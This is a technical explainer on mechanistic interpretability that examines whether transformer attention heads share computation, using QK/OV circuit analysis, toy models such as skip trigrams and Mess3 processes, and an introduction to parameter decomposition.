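# How to tell whether attention heads share computation in transformers

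## What attention heads compute and what it means to share a computation

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at every position. It alternates between MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately, and attention layers, which move information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and have the same design but different learned weights.

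Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a trained network's weights and activations, which algorithm the network carries out. They have mostly treated the single attention head as the natural unit of analysis, and sometimes this works well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example, the induction head. When "Harry Potter" has occurred earlier in a text and "Harry" comes up again, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely as the next word. Many other heads are hard to describe this way. One possible reason is that a computation can be spread across several heads, so that studying one head reveals only part of it. It is hard to tell whether this happens in a given case, partly because "these heads share a computation" can mean several different things.

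### One attention layer

The usual way to describe a transformer for this purpose comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from this vector through a linear map and adds its result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Information stays in the vector unless a later layer adds its negative.

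In the small four-layer language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained and decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, for example, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each attention layer has six heads of 128 dimensions. Each attention layer has four 768 by 768 weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, for queries, keys, values and outputs. Splitting $W_Q$ into six blocks of 128 rows gives each head $h$ its own 128 by 768 slice, $W_Q^h$, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ split the same way. $W_O$ splits into six blocks of 128 columns instead, so $W_O^h$ is 768 by 128.

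Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, after the rescaling (normalisation) that each layer applies to its input. One head then goes through these steps:

1. It computes a query $q_i^h = W_Q^h x_i$, a key $k_i^h = W_K^h x_i$ and a value $v_i^h = W_V^h x_i$ at every position, each a list of 128 numbers.
2. For each position $i$ and each position $j$ up to and including $i$, it takes the dot product $s_{ij}^h = q_i^h \cdot k_j^h$. This is the attention score.
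3. The softmax turns the scores of one query into positive weights that sum to one: $A_{ij}^h = e^{s_{ij}^h} / \sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}^h}$. These weights are the attention pattern.
4. It averages the values with these weights, $r_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h v_j^h$.
5. It maps the average back to 768 dimensions, $o_i^h = W_O^h r_i^h$.

(Implementations usually also divide the scores by $\sqrt{128}$. One can absorb that constant into $W_Q$, and the formulas here leave it out.)

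The layer as a whole adds $\sum_h o_i^h$ to the residual stream. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer presents this last step differently: it stacks the six vectors $r_i^h$ into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies that by the full $W_O$. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the two versions are equal, because multiplying a stacked vector by a matrix made of column blocks gives the sum of the blockwise products:

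$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r_i^1 \\ \vdots \\ r_i^6 \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r_i^1 + \dots + W_O^6 r_i^6 .$$

Stacking is faster on a computer. The sum makes it easier to see what each head contributes.

### The QK and OV circuits

Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

$$s_{ij}^h = (W_Q^h x_i)^\top (W_K^h x_j) = x_i^\top \left(W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h\right) x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}^h\, x_j .$$

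The product $W_{QK}^h$ is the head's QK circuit, and it decides where the head attends. The same substitution on the value side gives

$$o_i^h = W_O^h \sum_j A_{ij}^h W_V^h x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}^h\, W_{OV}^h\, x_j , \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h .$$

This is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from an attended position and what it writes. Both products are 768 by 768 but have rank at most 128, so a head can read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream. The products are also more meaningful than their factors, because doubling every entry of $W_Q^h$ and halving every entry of $W_K^h$ would leave every score unchanged.

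Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the two circuits separately. They imagine running a model once to record all its attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has only attention layers and we ignore normalisation, the second run's output is a linear function of the input tokens, because the softmax was the only other nonlinear step. This linearity follows from the model's formula, but training may still tie the two circuits together. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues compared several ways of extracting features from attention layers and concluded that where information moves is likely coupled with what information moves.

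Putting the heads back together, the layer writes

$$a_i = \sum_h \sum_j A_{ij}^h\, W_{OV}^h\, x_j .$$

Every term in this sum carries a single $h$. No query slice of one head ever multiplies a key slice of another, each head has its own softmax, and no head can react to what a neighbour in the same layer has just written. Heads in a layer interact through addition and in no other way. If two heads write into separate directions, which is easy when each uses at most 128 dimensions out of 768, later layers can still tell their contributions apart. If they write along the same direction, only the total survives. (The normalisation before the next layer adds a small complication. It divides the whole vector by its size, so a head that writes something very large shrinks everything else a little.)

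Heads in different layers can work together in more ways than heads in the same layer, because a later head can build its queries, keys or values from what an earlier head wrote. This is usually called composition, and induction heads depend on it. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, induction heads appeared only with two or more attention layers, and they relied on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. Composition is a sequence of different steps in different heads, so it is distinct from several heads carrying out one step together.

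### What the softmax ignores

Adding the same constant $c$ to all the scores of one query changes nothing, because $e^{c}$ appears in every term of the numerator and denominator and cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{j'} + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\, e^{s_j}}{e^{c} \sum_{j'} e^{s_{j'}}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{j'}}} .$$

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, but multiplying every score by a constant changes them. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 7, 6 and 5 give the same weights, while scores of 4, 2 and 0 give about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves both facts. It also shows that attention spreads evenly over all positions as the multiplier goes to zero, and that all attention goes to the highest-scoring position as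 the multiplier grows without bound.

Some weights therefore have no effect. Many transformers add a learned bias vector to every key, which shifts all of a given query's scores by the same amount. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) accordingly finds the key bias redundant. The same reasoning applies to any piece of a weight matrix that is proposed to implement a shared computation. If the piece raises all of a query's scores in a head by ten, it doesn't change that head's attention for that query. It affects attention only if it changes the differences between the scores of attended positions.

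The effect of a given difference in scores also depends on the head. When attention is sharply focused, it depends almost entirely on the ranking of the scores, so small changes have little effect until two scores swap places. In the 2024 paper's test on a small model trained for the purpose, random noise on the lengths of the internal vectors had to reach 11% before 1% of the sharply focused attention patterns moved to a different token. The same contribution to two heads' scores can therefore redirect one head without changing the other.

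Attention scores also depend on position. The model of Bushnaq and colleagues uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position in the sequence. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on position only through the offset $\tau$, the distance in tokens between them. The score becomes $x_i^\top W_Q^{h\top} R_\tau W_K^h x_j$, where $R_\tau$ is the rotation for that offset, so the same pair of contents can increase attention at one distance and decrease it at another.

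### Five meanings of "sharing"

A claim that heads share a computation can assert any of the following:

- One part of a weight matrix has slices in several heads. Example: a piece of $W_Q$ reads a single direction of the residual stream and adds something to the queries of all six heads.
- Several heads attend in the same way. Example: in the second layer of the model of Bushnaq and colleagues, several heads put substantial attention on the previous token.
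- Several heads add up to one output feature. Example: in the language model Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found an induction unit for the word "you" that lies almost equally in two heads of one layer.
- Heads hold redundant copies. Example: two heads each copy a name to the end of the sentence, and either copy would be enough to settle the prediction.
- One head corrects another's error. Example: one head makes a wrong word more likely as a side effect, and a different head pushes that word back down.

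The claim about weights is the weakest of these. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of a reading vector and a writing vector. In a query matrix, the writing vector has 768 entries, which fall into six blocks of 128 because the matrix itself is divided that way, with one block per head. A nonzero block means that the piece changes that head's queries. Whether this has any further effect depends on that head's keys and on the softmax. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves call nonzero weight in several heads weak evidence of a computation across heads.

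Similar attention patterns are stronger evidence of shared computation, but only on the QK side. Two heads can attend to the same token and move different information from it. A single head can move at most 128 dimensions of information from one position to another. To move more, the model has to give a second head the same attention pattern, and Elhage and colleagues report that models sometimes do this. Such heads have the same attention pattern but may share nothing else.

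The remaining three claims concern the sum of head outputs. If a direction $f$ in the residual stream represents some feature, such as "the next word is a name", then the layer's contribution to that feature is $f \cdot a_i = \sum_h f \cdot o_i^h$, with one term per head. In the invented example below, later layers work properly as long as this total lies between 1 and 2.5. The numbers show how two heads might reach that range and what total remains when one of them is removed.

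| Relation between the heads | Head A | Head B | Total | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| They are redundant copies | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B corrects A | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |

When two heads push the same feature in the same direction by equal amounts, their effects may add up or be redundant, depending on how much the later layers need. We therefore cannot identify redundancy from a head's weights or output without knowing how later layers use that output.

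Pruning experiments, which delete heads and measure the loss in performance, give some reason to expect redundancy in practice. The survey *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) reports that many heads can be removed with very little loss, a few are critical, and which ones matter varies with the task. The survey interprets this as a sign of redundancy, but it could equally mean that some heads do hardly anything on the task being tested, rather than that they duplicate other heads.

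One head can correct another's mistakes, and the structure of a head shows why a model could need this. Elhage and colleagues describe a head in a one-layer model that attends back to "keep" and raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head's effect is a product of two factors: how strongly the current word ("in" or "at") attends to "keep", and how much "keep", once attended to, promotes each possible next word ("mind" or "bay"). The second factor doesn't depend on the current word, so the head can't promote the two correct phrases without also promoting "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A different head that attends to "keep" only from "in", and lowers the probability of "bay" when it does, would correct "keep … in bay".

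If both heads are in the same layer, though, the correcting head cannot detect the error because it has no access to the other head's output. It can only compute an offsetting output from the same input. A head in a later layer can read what an earlier head wrote and respond to it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads that do something like this. These heads attend mostly to the current position and write back roughly the negative of what they read, which may clear out old information.

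More than one of the five can hold at once. A weight part with slices in several heads is compatible with all the others and implies none of them. Similar attention is also compatible with all the others, but heads can add up to one feature without it, for instance by fetching evidence for the same conclusion from different words. Correction is a form of adding up in which the signs differ, although differing signs alone do not establish it. Jermyn and colleagues often saw features that weight the current token positively and the previous token negatively, and they suggest that these may detect changes from one token to the next. If so, the subtraction would serve to detect the change, and neither term would be an error.

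Adding up and redundancy conflict, because two heads cannot both be necessary for a function and be spare copies of each other on the same input. There are intermediate cases, though. If a function needs a total contribution of at least 1 and three heads contribute 0.6 each, it survives the loss of any one head but not of two. The relation can also change with the input, since heads that duplicate each other on easy text might both be needed on harder text.

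### One head with several jobs

All five claims concern one computation and several heads. A single head can also perform several computations, which is a separate matter. In the model of Bushnaq and colleagues, the head with the strongest previous-token behaviour puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token. It also attends to punctuation and similar text boundaries, among other things. These two behaviours compete because the attention weights for each query sum to one, so attention to a comma leaves less for the previous token.

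The word "superposition" tends to blur this distinction. It usually means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. He and colleagues apply the idea to attention, and under their hypothesis of attention superposition they expect single units to be spread over several heads and single heads to contain several units. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term for a layer that implements more computations than the number of heads it spreads them across. Their narrower usage is more helpful here because it separates how many computations there are from where they are located. Six heads that jointly do exactly one thing would be distributed computation without superposition, while a head that does two things entirely by itself shares neither of them with any other head. Small models built so that the true computations are known can show both patterns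 at once, but evidence that a computation is spread over several heads is not evidence that any head contains several computations, or vice versa.

### Why it matters for work on single heads

Calling a head "the previous-token head" suggests that it only attends to the previous token and that no other head does so. Neither is true of the head just described, which also does other things and is not the only head in its layer that attends to the previous token. The name is a fair summary of what the head mostly does, but it becomes a problem when someone reasons from it as if it were a complete description.

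Ablation means removing or replacing part of a model to see what changes, and ablating single heads is one of the most common experiments in the field. The table above shows that the results can depend heavily on how the heads are related, which is unknown. Head A contributes to the feature in all three cases, but removing it leaves the function intact in the redundant case and breaks it in the other two. A researcher who sees no change may wrongly conclude that the head plays no part, when another head can do the same computation, while one who sees a large change may conclude that the function resides in that head, when it supplied only half of a sum. If the head also has unrelated functions, ablation stops those too, which may account for some of the damage.

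The same difficulty affects attempts to trace a model's reasoning from input to output. As He and colleagues note, when several heads compute a feature together, any one head's attention pattern does not explain the full mechanism and can mislead, because it also reflects whatever else that head is computing.

Mistakes matter more when editing a model, because the change is meant to last. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from using the previous token in some context and zeroes the output of the head that attends to it most. The neighbouring heads still attend to the previous token, and zeroing the head also removes part of the model's access to punctuation, which it may need for basic tasks such as closing a bracket.

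## Small models in which the computation is known

Nobody has a list of the computations inside a language model. When a head looks odd, it may share a computation with other heads, carry out several computations of its own, or look odd only because the analyst has divided the model in the wrong places. Researchers can remove much of this doubt by training very small transformers on data generated from rules they choose, so that they know what the model has to compute before they look at any head.

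### Skip trigrams

A skip trigram is a rule that leads from an earlier token and the current token to the next one. In the usual notation, [A] … [B] → [C] means that C is likely to come next when the current token is B and A occurred somewhere before it. The phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" from the previous section both have this form. A one-layer model can follow such a rule with one head, which attends from B back to A and raises the logit of C. (A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token, and a softmax over all the logits gives the probabilities.)

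Two rules conflict when they share an earlier token, called the source token, but need different outputs. The two "keep" phrases conflict, and so do [0] … [1] → [4] and [0] … [2] → [5], where the numbers are names of tokens. The current token changes only how strongly a head attends to the source token, not what the head writes from it, so one head cannot implement both rules. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of informal research notes, calls such rules OV-incoherent.

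This argument assumes the head takes what it writes from the source token. A head can also attend to the current token and read from it, which turned out to matter for the first experiments.

### Two heads and three rules

Two heads can follow both rules if each follows one. With a third rule, [0] … [3] → [6], there are more incompatible rules than heads. Suppose that when head A attends fully to the 0, it adds 4 to the logit of token 4, −4 to the logit of token 5 and 2 to the logit of token 6. Head B adds −4, 4 and 2 to the same three logits. When a head does not attend to the 0, it attends to another token and adds nothing to the logits.

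| Current token | Head A's weight on 0 | Head B's weight on 0 | Logit of 4 | Logit of 5 | Logit of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If these were the only three possible next tokens, the model would give the right one a probability of about 88% in the first two rows and 96% in the third. A single head handles each of the first two rules. For the third, both heads attend to the 0, their contributions to 4 and 5 cancel, and their contributions to 6 add up.

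Removing head B changes the third row to 4, −4 and 2, so the model predicts 4 after a 3. A researcher who studied head A alone would wrongly conclude that the full model follows the rule [0] … [3] → [4].

The scheme also works for more than three rules. Each output token has a pair of numbers, the amounts that heads A and B write to its logit, and each current token has a pair of attention weights. The logit is the dot product of the two pairs. If the output pairs lie on a circle, a pair of weights that points towards one of them gives that output the highest logit. Attention weights cannot be negative, so these directions must all lie within a quarter of the circle. As the number of rules grows, the directions get closer together, and the heads need larger output weights to keep the correct output's logit well above the others.

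### The 2023 toy model and its second reading

To test whether training produces such arrangements, Anthropic trained one-layer transformers with trivial embeddings on sequences of random tokens in which certain OV-incoherent skip trigrams occurred more often than chance. When the data contained more of these incompatible rules than the model had heads, the model spread the rules across its heads. In the example in Anthropic's notes, each rule involved at least two heads. Anthropic describes this as superposition over attention heads and advises caution about studying one head in isolation.

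At this point nobody had worked out the algorithm. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) returned to the problem with a simpler two-head model and found that two heads are enough for a large number of these rules, with zero loss. The solution works like this:

1. The first head always attends to the current token and raises the logit of that token's partner, which is 4 for token 1 and 5 for token 2. It does this whether or not a 0 occurred earlier.
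2. The second head attends to the 0 if there is one, and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of what the first head writes.

Suppose the current token is 1 and the first head adds 6 to the logit of token 4. If a 0 appears earlier in the sequence, the total is 6 + 0 = 6 and the model predicts 4. If no 0 appears, the total is 6 − 6 = 0 and the model gives every next token the same probability, which is correct for random data.

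The two heads perform one lookup and one conditional cancellation, rather than a separate computation for each rule. Both get their information from the current token, which determines the rule that applies, so the rules never conflict. The 0 matters only because it draws the second head's attention away. The same two heads can therefore implement ten rules as easily as three, so comparing the number of rules with the number of heads was misleading.

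Anthropic was therefore no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least if superposition means representing features as directions in activation space. The trained models are also less tidy than the algorithm, since they divide the rules between the two heads.

The revision weakens the claim that the layer held more functions than heads, but the computation still needs both heads, which add contributions of opposite sign to the logit of 4. Without the second head, the tidy version of the model would predict 4 after every 1, even with no 0 before it. Without the first head, the second would have nothing to cancel and would lower the logit of 4 whenever the 0 is missing.

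### Separating the rules with gates

If a trained layer has spread its rules over several heads, one can try to train a second layer that produces the same output with each rule in its own head. Gated attention blocks take this approach for skip trigrams. The new layer has twice as many heads as the old one, and each head has a gate that multiplies its attention weight for each pair of positions by a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes the new layer to reproduce the old layer's output and penalises it when several gates are open for the same pair of positions.

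In one test, the original layer had four heads and followed five rules that shared the source token 0. Four of the rules each worked through a single head, while the fifth, [0] … [4] → [9], depended on all four heads together. In the eight-head replacement, every rule had one head that was sufficient by itself, so removing any or all of the other heads still left the right token with the highest logit.

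This standard is fairly lenient, because a token can keep the highest logit while its probability drops a lot. The replacement also has different weights from the original. It shows that a layer with one rule per head can produce the same outputs, but not how the original layer produces them. The same limit applies to Low-Rank Sparse Attention, the replacement layer that He and colleagues trained for language models. Because the penalty applies only to heads that attend from the same position to the same position, it does not discourage heads from working together by attending to different tokens.

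### Two source tokens and one answer

A second toy model, called OV-coherent, was a reply to the skip-trigram work and tests this kind of cooperation. Each sequence contains two signal tokens (each 1, 2, 3 or 4), some irrelevant tokens, and a final 0, at which the model must answer. The answer depends on which two signals appear, regardless of order, so there are ten possible pairs, counting repeats such as (3, 3). A one-layer model with two heads, each five dimensions wide, solved the task perfectly.

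The two heads learned opposite priority orders. The first attends to a 2 if the sequence contains one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The second uses the order 1, 4, 3, 2. Each head therefore puts nearly all its attention on one signal, and together they attend to both.

A head's order of preference also shows which signals are absent. If the first head attends to a 3, the sequence contains no 2, because the head would have attended to the 2 instead. The head can therefore raise only (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 4), leaving out (2, 3). Suppose the signals are 3 and 4. The second head attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, and raises (2, 4), (3, 4) and (4, 4). Only (3, 4) is raised by both heads, so it ends up highest.

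A published comment on the work showed that one head is enough for all ten rules, so the two-head model is a weaker case of superposition than it first appears. The single head attends equally to all signal tokens, and each signal adds 2 to the score of every mixed pair that contains it and 3 to the score of its own repeated pair. With signals 3 and 4, the pair (3, 4) scores 2 + 2 = 4, while (3, 3) and (4, 4) score 3 each and every other pair scores at most 2. With two 3s, (3, 3) scores 6 and no other pair scores more than 4. Averaging by the attention weights halves all these scores without changing their order. The head only needs to tell the four signals apart, and four dimensions are enough for that.

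The comment's objection is that the ten rules are not ten separate computations. On this view, each head in the trained model carries out about half of one computation, so the layer does not perform more computations than it has heads. One of the model's creators later largely accepted this. He added that two heads with one dimension each could still solve the task, although the one-head solution is unavailable at that size, and that models with wider heads still used the two-head scheme even though one head would have been enough.

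In the second observation, training spread a computation over two heads although one would have been enough. We therefore can't conclude that a single head performs a function just because one could.

### Five attention functions in two heads

Both disputes came from uncertainty about what to count. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) avoids the problem by fixing the number of functions in advance. The target is a layer with five heads, each with its own random attention patterns and OV matrix, both very sparse. A two-head model has to imitate this layer. It learns a two-by-five mixing matrix $M$ and uses it to combine the five attention patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two.

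If $A^k$ and $W^k$ are the pattern and OV matrix of the $k$-th original function, and $m_k$ is the $k$-th column of $M$, multiplying out the two mixed heads gives

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{l} (m_k \cdot m_l)\, A^k\, W^l\, x .$$

The terms with $k = l$ are the functions that the model is supposed to compute. The other terms are errors that combine one function's attention pattern with another's OV matrix. They would all be zero if the five columns were at right angles to each other, which is impossible in two dimensions. But when the patterns and matrices are sparse, most error terms are zero on most inputs, and a final step that sets negative outputs to zero removes some of the rest.

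The five columns, plotted as points in the plane, strongly resembled the geometry of earlier toy models of feature superposition. The signs of superposition mostly disappeared when the OV matrices were dense. This fits the formula, because dense matrices make the error terms matter.

This is a cleaner but less realistic case of more attention functions than heads. The model receives the five correct attention patterns as input and mixes them linearly, whereas a real head has to produce its pattern from queries and keys through a softmax, and its OV matrix doesn't have to follow the same mixture. The experiment is evidence that this kind of compression can be worthwhile despite the errors it causes, but it doesn't show whether ordinary attention heads can learn to do it.

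### Sequences whose best prediction is known

Other studies use random processes for which the best possible prediction can be calculated. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Mess3, a family of processes with three hidden states. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits one of three tokens. The token that matches the new state has probability $\alpha$, and the other two share the rest equally.

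The transformer sees only the tokens. To predict well, it needs the probability of each hidden state given everything so far, often called its belief. Take $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. Before any token arrives, each state has a probability of one third. A token 0 raises the probability of state 0 to 0.60, which is 0.27 above the starting value. One step later, if we ignore the new token, some of that information has gone, because the process may have moved, and the probability is 0.48, or 0.15 above the starting value. After another step the excess is 0.08. It shrinks each time by the same factor,

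$$\zeta = 1 - 3x = 0.55 .$$

This factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities, a number by which the matrix stretches or shrinks certain vectors. Exact Bayesian updating goes through the tokens one by one, and each step depends on the result of the last. A single attention layer cannot do that, since it adds up separate contributions from all positions at once. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore derived the update that is available to such a layer:

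$$\text{belief at } d = \pi + \sum_{s \le d} \zeta^{\,d-s}\, \Delta(z_s) .$$

Here $\pi$ is the starting belief, $z_s$ is the token at position $s$, and $\Delta(z_s)$ is the shift that this token causes when it is new. The formula lets us predict, before looking at the model, that a head's attention should fall by a factor of 0.55 with every step back and that its OV circuit should supply the shifts.

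With one head, the trained models closely matched the prediction. Attention depended almost entirely on distance and decayed at the predicted rate, and the OV outputs formed three clusters, one per token, at the corners of a triangle. The MLP layer then brought this approximate belief close to the exact one. The formula fit the models best for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worse outside that range.

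If $x$ is greater than one third, $\zeta$ is negative. At $x = 0.5$ the process never stays in the same state, and $\zeta = -0.5$. A token that suggests state 0 now is evidence against state 0 one step later and weaker evidence for it two steps later. The required weights are −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on. One head cannot produce these alternating signs because attention weights are never negative. As Piotrowski and colleagues expected, single-head models trained on such processes represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. Two-head models converged to the predicted solution. Their heads write in opposite directions, so one supplies the positive contributions and the other the negative ones.

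This case avoids the counting problem of the skip-trigram models. It has one hidden process and one update, and a known property of attention prevents any single head from computing that update.

### Several independent processes at once

Real text presumably reflects many things that vary more or less independently, such as topic, grammar and tone. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) built an artificial version by running five small processes in parallel. Three were Mess3 processes, which have three tokens each, and two came from a related family with four tokens each. At every step, the five outputs together determine one visible token, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens, plus one that marks the start. The model receives each token only as an integer, such as 347, which does not show that five processes generated the sequence.

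A belief about the hidden state of one process, or factor, varies in two dimensions. If the five factors are independent, a model can track a separate belief about each in 10 dimensions. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers and measured how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activations. The number fell to about 10 during training. By the same measure, a representation of all combinations would need 135. The five beliefs lay in subspaces at right angles to each other. Models with 480 dimensions, which had room for every combination, gave similar results, so lack of space does not explain the low number of dimensions used.

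*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined transformers trained on factored processes. It reports that the attention circuits need not follow the factors, so a factor may not have its own head or set of heads, even though the updates are independent and the beliefs occupy separate subspaces.

The known update determines how much each earlier token should shift the belief about each factor. The layer adds every head's contribution to that shift, and only the total enters the residual stream, so any division of the total among the heads gives the same prediction and the same loss.

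### Effective subspace attention

Checking such a total requires both the attention map and what the OV circuit writes, because the same attention weight of 0.4 on a token can raise a belief, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the OV circuit. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* therefore introduces effective subspace attention, a single number that combines the attention patterns with what the OV circuits write into one factor's subspace.

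The simplest case is easy to write down. Suppose that when head $h$ attends to a token, it writes into factor $n$'s subspace some multiple $g_n^h$ of the correct shift for that token. The multiple can be negative. If $A_\tau^h$ is the head's attention weight on the token $\tau$ steps back, the effective attention of the whole layer for that factor is

$$E_n(\tau) = \sum_h g_n^h\, A_\tau^h ,$$

and for a Mess3 factor with eigenvalue $\lambda_n$ it should equal $\lambda_n^\tau$ at every earlier token. At $\tau = 0$ there is more freedom, because the token's own embedding is already in the residual stream and can supply part of the shift.

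In an example with two heads and one factor of eigenvalue −0.5, head A has a multiple of 1 and head B has a multiple of −1, so the effective attention is A's weight minus B's. The table gives two invented solutions for the fourth token of a sequence.

| Tokens back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required total | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Tidy solution, head A | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
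| Tidy solution, head B | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Mixed solution, head A | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Mixed solution, head B | 0.075 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| A minus B, either solution | 0.375 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 |

In the tidy solution, head A attends only to tokens at even distances and head B only to tokens at odd ones, apart from the current token, so an observer might guess the scheme. A real softmax would give very small weights instead of exact zeros. In the mixed solution, neither pattern resembles a decaying alternation. Head A puts eight times as much weight on the token two steps back as on the one before it, and head B puts more weight three steps back than two. But the two solutions have the same effective attention at every position and write exactly the same output. The embedding provides the missing 0.625 for the current token.

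The sum recovers the computation, but someone who looked only at the maps might dismiss the mixed heads as noise or invent a separate explanation for each. Calculating the sum requires knowing which subspace belongs to which factor and which shift each token should cause. Researchers know both for the artificial process, but in a language model they would first have to find them.

### What decides how heads divide the work

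*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found three arrangements: a head may specialise in one factor, several heads may combine to update one factor, or a head may contribute to several factors. Which arrangement emerges depends on the eigenvalues of the process, the number of heads available and the course of training.

The formula for effective attention shows why the eigenvalues and the number of heads matter. A head has one attention pattern for everything it writes, but it can scale that pattern by a different multiple in each subspace. Two factors that both have eigenvalue 0.7 require the same pattern, so one head can handle both. With eigenvalues 0.7 and 0.3, the required patterns decay at different rates, so one head cannot match both. Two heads can, most obviously by handling one factor each.

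Now suppose the eigenvalues are 0.7 and −0.7. With separate heads, the first factor needs one head and the second needs two, because its weights alternate in sign. If the factors share heads, two are enough for both. One head attends to even distances and the other to odd distances, each with weights that shrink as $0.7^\tau$. The first factor adds the two heads' contributions, and the second subtracts the odd head's contribution from the even head's. Both factors need both heads, so neither head can be assigned to a single factor, even though the two processes are unrelated.

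The same method works for less symmetrical eigenvalues, such as 0.7 and −0.3. Let the first head attend one, two and three steps back in the proportions 0.40, 0.58 and 0.32, and the second in the proportions 1.00, 0.40 and 0.37. Half the sum of these patterns is about 0.70, 0.49 and 0.34, the sequence required for the first factor. Half the difference, subtracting the second head's pattern from the first's, is about −0.30, 0.09 and −0.03, the sequence required for the second factor. Neither head's pattern corresponds to either eigenvalue.

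These constructions show what heads can do, but training may not find them. If a layer has more heads than it needs, the work can be divided among them in many ways that produce the same output and therefore the same prediction loss. The starting weights and the path of training then determine which division the model learns. Two models that make identical predictions could therefore have different heads, and a detailed account of the heads in one might not apply to the other. Piotrowski and colleagues found a related limit, as their formula no longer matched individual heads in detail when the first layer had many of them.

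### From small models to language models

The results on random processes are the strongest evidence so far that heads can share a computation. In the negative-eigenvalue case, the researchers predicted that heads would share the computation, removed the second head from the design, and saw performance fall. The results on factored processes show that sharing can also extend across unrelated computations, so separate subspaces in the residual stream are not evidence of separate heads.

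These tasks don't show how often heads share computation in language models, because their designers chose conditions that make sharing likely or unavoidable. The skip-trigram data has more conflicting rules than heads, and the negative eigenvalue rules out a one-head solution. Such conflicts may be common or rare in ordinary text. Large models also have many more heads and layers, so they could give each function its own head, or use an earlier layer to add the information a later head needs to the current token. After studying toy models, Anthropic reported significant evidence that real language models have attention superposition and attention representations that extend over several layers. But the true computations in those models are unknown, so the strength of this evidence depends on the methods used to find them.

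The small models provide a check on those methods. Both solutions in the table of effective attention contain the same shared computation, so a reliable method should detect it in both. Comparing attention patterns would probably detect it in the tidy heads but miss it in the mixed ones. Removing one head at a time would show that each head matters, but not that the heads jointly compute a single difference. This is one reason to test heads together as well as separately.

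## Splitting query, key, value and output matrices into parts

To study sharing in a language model, researchers first need candidates for what the heads might share, and they can look for these in the weights. Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and tries to identify which pieces the model needs at each token. It assumes that a network doesn't use all its weights on every input. For example, a piece that reads a direction absent from the current residual stream contributes nothing at that token.

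Bushnaq and colleagues developed the version called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, and applied it to the four-layer model described earlier.

### A matrix as a sum of subcomponents

VPD writes a weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a subcomponent, one of the rank-one pieces introduced earlier, with reading vector $v_c$ and writing vector $u_c$. Given an input $x$, it computes the number $v_c \cdot x$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents miss, so the subcomponents and $\Delta$ always sum to the original matrix. Training makes $\Delta$ as small as possible.

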